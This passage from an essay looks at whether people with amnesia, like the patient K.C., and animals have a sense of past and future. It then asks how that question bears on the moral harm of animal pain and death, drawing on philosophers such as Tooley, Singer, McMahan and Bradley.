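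Brother John's case is also a problem for Morin's explanation. He too had trouble talking to himself silently, but he knew who he was, made plans, and was sad rather than joyful. They may have differed because Taylor's stroke also took away her memories and paralysed her right arm. Someone who remembers nothing about her life might find herself entirely in the present even if she could still talk. Strokes often damage several abilities at once, so the other patients' trouble with remembering may not be due to the loss of their inner voice either.

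Taylor says that during her recovery, someone might ask her who the president of the United States was, and she would think about it for hours. She would eventually picture a man's silhouette for "president" and a map for "United States", but could not connect the two. To work on a question for hours, she must have kept a goal in mind, even if she was not thinking about the future. By then, however, she understood at least some words, so we can't infer from this what she could do on the first afternoon.

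Nautilus' *What Happens When You Can't Talk to Yourself* describes Phillips, a woman whose inner monologue disappeared for several months after she developed severe aphasia. Now in her forties, she still speaks in fragments and asks where her thirties went. She clearly has a sense of her own past and is upset at having lost part of it. But her inner monologue had already returned when she said this, so we can't tell how she thought about time without it.

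### K.C.'s knowledge of time

A motorcycle accident left K.C. unable to relive his past or imagine his future, but he kept his language. Tulving, Schacter and colleagues (1988), in *Priming of Semantic Autobiographical Knowledge*, found that he also had normal intelligence and could still reason fairly well. When Tulving asked him what he would be doing the next day, he paused for 15 seconds and said he did not know. He could repeat the question, so he had not forgotten it. Asked to describe his state of mind, he said, "Blank, I guess." He compared it to being told to find a chair in an empty room, and to swimming in the middle of a lake with nothing to hold on to.

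Keller and K.C. both used the word "blank", and Taylor said that she had only the present. Many scientists and philosophers have similarly described people with K.C.'s kind of amnesia as "stuck in time". The philosopher Carl Craver complains in Washington University's *Those with episodic amnesia are not ‘stuck in time’* that people who say this have not tested what these patients know about time. *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) brings together K.C.'s test results.

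K.C. understood very well what it means for something to be past or future. He said that future events are ones "that haven't happened yet", and that he could change the future by doing different things but could not change the past. When Shayna Rosenbaum, one of the researchers, asked why an event that is in the future now won't always be in the future, he answered, "Because time moves on." According to Campbell, creatures with only phase time lack this understanding.

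K.C. could also place himself in time. For example, he knew that his brother had died. When the researchers gave him 15 events from his life between 1960 and 1981 to put on a timeline, he got ten in the right order. He did not know about four of the others, three of which were accidents in which he had lost consciousness. But he put the events too close to each other and to the present, and he consistently thought he was about ten years younger than he was. In Latham and colleagues' terms, K.C. could represent events as past and relate them to one another, but was worse at judging how long ago they had happened.

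Someone can describe time correctly without caring about it, so the researchers also looked at K.C.'s attitudes to time and his choices. On a questionnaire, his score for living for present pleasures was in the lowest one per cent. He had been something of a daredevil before the accident, but afterwards he was calm and quiet.

The researchers also offered K.C. choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. Most people will wait for a larger reward only if it is large enough to make up for the delay. With rewards of $100 and $2,000 and delays of up to ten years, K.C. weighed time against money much as people without amnesia did. If he had been trapped in the present, he should have given later rewards hardly any weight, and if delays had meant nothing to him, he should always have chosen the larger reward.

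### Regret without memories

Regret is a more demanding test, because someone who expects to regret a choice has to think of a time when the choice will already be in the past. Craver and colleagues report that K.C. was as susceptible as other people to the *Allais paradox*, which some researchers explain by anticipated regret. In a standard version, people first choose between these options:

- $1 million for certain
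- an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing

Many prefer the certain million. They then choose between these:

- an 11 per cent chance of $1 million
- a 10 per cent chance of $5 million

This time, many of the same people prefer the chance of $5 million. But the second pair of options is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from each, which shouldn't change their preference. One explanation is that they foresee how much they would regret giving up a certain million and getting nothing.

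K.C. may have foreseen this too, but people may also like certainty without thinking about future regret. His conversation gives some reason to prefer this second explanation. He could say what regret is and how to recognise it in someone's voice, but he could not think of anything he regretted, or anything his mother or Richard Nixon might regret. If he could not come up with a regret when asked, he probably wasn't imagining one when he made his choices.

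### What K.C. had lost

Craver and colleagues conclude that the human sense of time is probably many things, only some of which K.C. had lost. This seems right, because he could reason about time without mental time travel. The two must therefore be at least partly separate. Hoerl and McCormack can accept this, because they count thinking about other times as temporal reasoning even when the person doesn't relive them.

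K.C.'s blank may also have had less to do with time than with imagination. According to Craver and colleagues, people with this kind of amnesia often have great difficulty imagining scenes of any kind, and even retelling familiar stories. Someone who can't picture a beach at no particular time would understandably be unable to picture tomorrow. This would support De Brigard's doubts about autonoetic consciousness, because K.C. could have lost the ability to imagine a detailed scene rather than a special awareness of himself in time.

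K.C. is an unusually severe case, and his brain damage went beyond the hippocampus, but other patients show the same pattern. Three others with episodic amnesia also made normal choices between earlier and later rewards and did not live only for the present. A fourth, D.B., could answer similar questions about the past and future. In *Individuals With Amnesia are not Stuck in Time*, Kwan tested patients whose amnesia had different causes, partly to see whether they were prone to risky choices. In *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*, Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues found neither in a person with episodic amnesia.

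K.C. was about 30 when he had his accident, so he had learned about time while he could still remember his life. Like Brother John, he may have kept abilities that he could not have acquired in his later condition. Children who grow up with poor episodic memory would be a better test of whether people need it to learn about time. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with early damage to the hippocampus, in one case from birth. They had trouble remembering events in their lives, but had learned to talk and read and had attended ordinary schools. A child can therefore learn a great deal with very little episodic memory, and may also be able to learn that past events are over.

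But she could learn that fact from other people, and a rat could not. Perhaps K.C. could think about the past because he still had words for it, and Brother John because he still remembered events. Someone with neither language nor memories of events would be closer to a rat or a newborn than any of these people. Taylor comes closest to this, because she lost both her language and the memories of her life, and she says she lived in the present. But unlike K.C., she could describe those days years later, so she must still have been storing new memories. We therefore can't infer from her case how K.C. would have thought about time if he had lost his language as well.

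## Does it matter morally whether a mind has a past and a future?

Suppose a vet can either cure a dog's abscess with an operation that will hurt for a week or put the dog down painlessly. If the dog lives only in the present, it can't look forward to the healthy years that would follow the operation. Many philosophers think the pain would still harm the dog, because suffering harms any creature that can feel it. They disagree about whether a painless death would harm it too. Some think death would harm the dog only if it had a sense of its own future.

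The answer affects farm animals as well as sick pets. McMahan (2015) notes in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death* that beef cattle can live for 30 years or more, but farmers normally kill them at about three. Someone who thinks that suffering harms cattle but painless death doesn't may object to factory farms and see nothing wrong with a farm that treats its animals well before killing them.

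### Suffering

Browning and Veit (2025), in *Self-Awareness and Personhood in Non-Human Animals*, hold that all suffering matters because it matters to the animal that feels it. They reject the view, influenced by Thomas Aquinas, that an animal's pain counts for less because the animal can't reflect on it rationally. Some humans can't either, and we don't dismiss their pain. Browning and Veit accept that self-awareness makes more kinds of suffering possible, such as shame and hopelessness.

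In *Suffering and Moral Status*, McMahan imagines creatures that feel pleasure and pain but have no memories, desires, hopes or fears. He thinks their pain is bad and that we have a reason to stop it. But he also thinks they are *replaceable*, a term he takes from Peter Singer, meaning that it would make no difference if one of them ceased to exist and another just like it began to have the same pleasant experiences. In his view, a painless death doesn't harm such a creature, because nothing in its mind connects it to the life it would have had.

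More controversially, McMahan thinks that a person's suffering matters more than equally bad suffering in one of these creatures. In his illustration, the person's suffering counts double, so her pain of −90 counts as −180 and outweighs a simple creature's pain of −100. Singer says that "pain is pain". McMahan points out that pain usually does a person more harm, since it can stop her from doing or enjoying anything else. That may be why we are inclined to give her pain extra weight, and we can account for this harm without counting the pain itself for more.

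### Wanting to go on living

Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, argued that a right to life requires a sense of oneself as lasting through time:

1. A creature has a right to something only if it is capable of wanting it.
2. A right to life is a right to go on existing as a subject of experiences.
3. A creature can't want something unless it has the concepts needed to think of it.
4. So a creature has a right to life only if it has the concept of a self that goes on having experiences, and believes that it is such a self.

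He supported the second step by imagining that someone reprograms an adult's brain, so that the body survives with completely different memories, beliefs and personality. We would say that this violated the person's right to life, although no organism died. People who are asleep or temporarily depressed may have no wish to live at the moment, but they still have the concepts the argument requires.

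Tooley accepted that newborn babies therefore have no right to life, whereas adult cats, dogs and polar bears may have one. A creature without this right could still have other rights. In his view, torturing a newborn kitten for an hour is seriously wrong but killing it is not, although most adult humans would choose an hour of torture over death.

The first step is the weakest. Tooley considers a young child who has inherited an estate but can't yet understand what an estate is. He is inclined to say that she will acquire a right to it only when she matures. It seems more natural to say the estate is already hers. If it is, someone can have a right to something she can't yet want, and a baby might have a right to life.

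Singer draws a similar line but bases it on preferences, not rights. He calls any being that is aware of itself as existing over time a *person*, whatever its species. Persons can have preferences about their future, and death frustrates those preferences, so he thinks that, other things being equal, killing a person is worse than killing a merely conscious being. According to *Animals, mental time travel and the harm of death* (2026), Singer allows that many animals may have such preferences, though probably fewer and weaker ones than ours. Martha Nussbaum thinks death harms an animal when it interrupts the animal's long-term projects and makes them futile. She thinks such projects involve mental time travel, which she attributes to all mammals and birds but probably not to fish.

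### What a creature loses by dying

The main reply to these views is the *deprivation account*, which holds that death is bad for a creature because it takes away a good future, whether or not the creature can think about that future. In *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*, Bradley defends a version that compares how well a cow's whole life goes if it dies now with how well it would otherwise have gone. If the cow would have had five more pleasant years, its death is bad for it.

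Christopher Belshaw objects that death is bad only for someone with a *categorical desire*, one that doesn't depend on being alive. A bedridden woman who is tired of living may want painkillers, but only if she is going to be alive to need them, so this desire gives her no reason to go on. Bradley replies that a cow walking towards some grass simply wants the grass, and its desire isn't conditional on being alive. He adds that if the woman would have found new things to want within a few days, her death would be a misfortune even though she doesn't want them yet.

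David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* that the value of a life is not the sum of the value of its moments. For example, he thinks it is better for someone to save a troubled marriage than to be equally happy with a new partner, because her earlier efforts then prove worthwhile. Since a cow can't care about its life as a whole, Velleman concludes that it has good and bad moments but no good or bad life that death could make worse. As Bradley points out, this implies that a future of constant torture would be no worse for the cow than a future of happiness and freedom, which is very hard to believe. Even if stories like that of the marriage add value to human lives, a cow's good moments can still add up when the cow can't consider them together.

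Human infants are a problem for anyone who thinks that death harms only those who can think about their future. A newborn has no plans and no idea what death is, yet most of us think that her death is a terrible loss *to her* and not just to her parents.

But infants are also a problem for the simple deprivation account, which implies that the worst time to die is immediately after one begins to exist, when one has the most to lose. On this account, if we begin to exist at conception, a zygote that dies at once suffers a greater misfortune than a woman who dies at 20. McMahan finds this implausible. On his *time-relative interest account*, the badness of a death depends on how much good life the victim loses and on how strongly memories, desires and intentions would have connected her mind at the time of death to her later mind.

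Suppose that by dying, a woman of 20 loses 60 good years, a newborn 80 and a dog ten. We might multiply these years by a number that reflects how strongly each is connected to its future self. If we make up weights of 0.9 for the woman, 0.1 for the newborn and 0.2 for the dog, the woman's loss counts as 54 years, the newborn's as eight and the dog's as two. Death still harms the newborn and the dog, but it harms the woman far more.

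This account can support putting the dog down. McMahan describes an animal that we can save from a painless death only by causing it moderate suffering for a few days. It would then live for five years in a neutral state, followed by ten in comfort. The suffering counts in full because it is immediate, but the happiness is so distant that it may count for very little, so it could be better to let the animal die.

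Harman (2011), in *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death*, rejects the idea that we have strong reasons not to hurt animals but no strong reasons not to kill them. Harman's counterexample to McMahan is a sick horse called Tommy. Without surgery, Tommy will be comfortable for five years, then suffer horribly for several months and die. With surgery, he will suffer less severely for two weeks and then live healthily for 15 years. Harman thinks McMahan's account implies that we should not operate, because it discounts the distant suffering. McMahan replies that Tommy's future interests count as well as his present ones. Tommy will be alive in five years whatever we do, and will then have a strong interest in not suffering horribly.

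The reply works for Tommy but not for the dog, which will have no future interests if the vet puts it down. A toddler who needs a painful operation is also only weakly connected to the woman she will become, and few parents would take that as a reason to let her die. McMahan can answer that the toddler has much more to lose than a dog, but this answer relies on the amount of good life at stake, as the simple deprivation account does.

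### Ranking minds by their sense of time

In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Tom Regan argued that every *subject-of-a-life* has equal inherent value and a right to respectful treatment. Such a creature has, among other things, beliefs, desires, feelings, memory and a sense of the future, including its own. Regan thought that normal mammals over a year old clearly qualify. He held that meeting this criterion is enough to have rights but isn't required, so a newborn or a fish that doesn't meet it might still have them.

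Gary Varner, in *Personhood, Ethics, and Animal Cognition* (2012), ranks creatures at three levels, partly by whether they have Tulving's autonoetic consciousness. A merely sentient animal that went skydiving would feel only the rush of adrenalin afterwards. A *near-person* could relive the fall, and a person could also make it part of her life story. In a review of the book, Andrews (2014) reports that Varner counts chimpanzees, dolphins, elephants and scrub jays as near-persons, and thinks that rats, monkeys and parrots might be. He counts no animals as persons.

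Varner's ranking goes beyond the evidence, since nobody has shown that scrub jays relive anything. It also has difficulty with K.C., who had lost mental time travel but still took the future into account in his choices. It would be absurd to say that killing him would have been less serious than killing a scrub jay. Varner could answer that K.C. still knew facts about his own life, but that would mean that knowing such facts matters more than being able to relive one's past.

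K.C. also illustrates the criticism in *Animals, mental time travel and the harm of death* that philosophers exaggerate how much human desires and projects depend on mental time travel, and then expect the same of animals. An animal might pursue a goal over several days without picturing the result.

### Is pain worse for a creature that lives in the present?

People have traditionally argued that pain is easier on animals because they don't dread it as we dread a visit to the dentist. Rollin (2011), in *Animal Pain*, answers that by the same reasoning an animal can't look forward to the end of its pain, so it has no hope and the pain is all it experiences.

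Sahar Akhtar also argued in 2011 that pain may sometimes be worse for animals. Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species* sets out her reasons. People can take comfort in remembering times without pain, expect the pain to stop, or remind themselves what it is for. A dog having an injection doesn't know what it is for. Akhtar suspects that the worst position is to have enough sense of time to fear pain but not enough to foresee relief. Findings in humans support both sides, since familiar pains tend to hurt less, while anxious anticipation can make pain worse.

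Fear of pain requires little sense of time. *Animals Suffer Too* (Rakover, 2019) describes a 1975 experiment in which Rakover shocked rats in one box while a light was on, then put them in a second box where a weak shock gradually grew stronger. The rats could escape it only by returning to the first box, where the light was on again. They stayed in the second box until the new shock was about 23 per cent as strong as the original. They accepted some pain to avoid a place they feared, so they suffered from fear as well as pain. But a learned association between the light and the shock could produce this fear without any thought about the future.

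Something like relief may be just as simple. Rollin cites experiments by Jay Weiss in which animals that heard a warning before each shock reacted much less badly than animals that couldn't tell when one was coming, perhaps because the warned animals could relax when there was no warning. An animal without mental time travel could therefore have some fear and some relief, though it couldn't worry about next month's pain or take comfort in the thought that today's will be over by then.

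Whether the dog or the woman is worse off probably depends on the kind of pain. The short, useful pain of an injection may be worse for the dog, and a terminal illness may be worse for the woman. Rakover doubts that we can measure how much suffering thinking adds or removes, so we can't say which of them suffers more overall.

An owner may think months of nausea are worth enduring to extend a pet's life, but Rollin thinks a pet with cancer can neither understand this trade-off nor value the extra life. He is right that the animal will go through treatment without knowing why, which is a reason to take its suffering very seriously. But it doesn't follow that the extra years would be worth nothing to it. Doctors treating a toddler with cancer still count the years she could gain, even though she can't understand the trade-off either.

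### If the evidence changed

Better evidence about whether dogs have a sense of their own future would change some of these positions much more than others:

| Position | If dogs can think about their own future | If dogs live only in the present |
|---|---|---|
| Tooley | They may have a right to life | They have no right to life |
| Singer | Death frustrates their preferences | They are merely conscious |
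| Regan | They are subjects-of-a-life if they meet his other conditions | They might still have rights, but on some other basis |
| McMahan | Death is a greater harm to them | Death is a small harm, or none |
| Varner | They may be near-persons | They are merely sentient |
| Bradley | Death can be bad for them | Death can be bad for them |
| Browning and Veit, on suffering | Their suffering matters | Their suffering matters |

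People who accept the deprivation account might still revise their view of how bad a dog's death is. Browning and Veit accept the account but think death does additional harm to a creature with plans for its future.

Evidence about infants would also affect some positions more than others. Wechsler reports that children become aware of themselves as continuing through time only at about four. If so, Tooley would have to deny most three-year-olds a right to life, although he had suggested a week after birth as a practical limit for infanticide. Children may meet his requirement sooner, since Emily, at about two, was talking about things that had happened to her. The brain scans suggesting that one-year-olds store memories of single pictures make no difference to Tooley's position, because a baby can have a memory without a concept of herself. They matter a little more to McMahan's, since he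 thinks memories help to connect a baby to her later self, though infantile amnesia soon breaks many of those connections.

While the evidence is so uncertain, we might give animals the benefit of the doubt and assume that they have mental time travel. *Animals, mental time travel and the harm of death* points out, however, that the more species have this ability, the more it is likely to vary between them, and the less confident we can be that it gives any particular animal long-term projects or desires about its future. Even if a jay can imagine tomorrow's breakfast, for example, it may have no desire to be alive next year.
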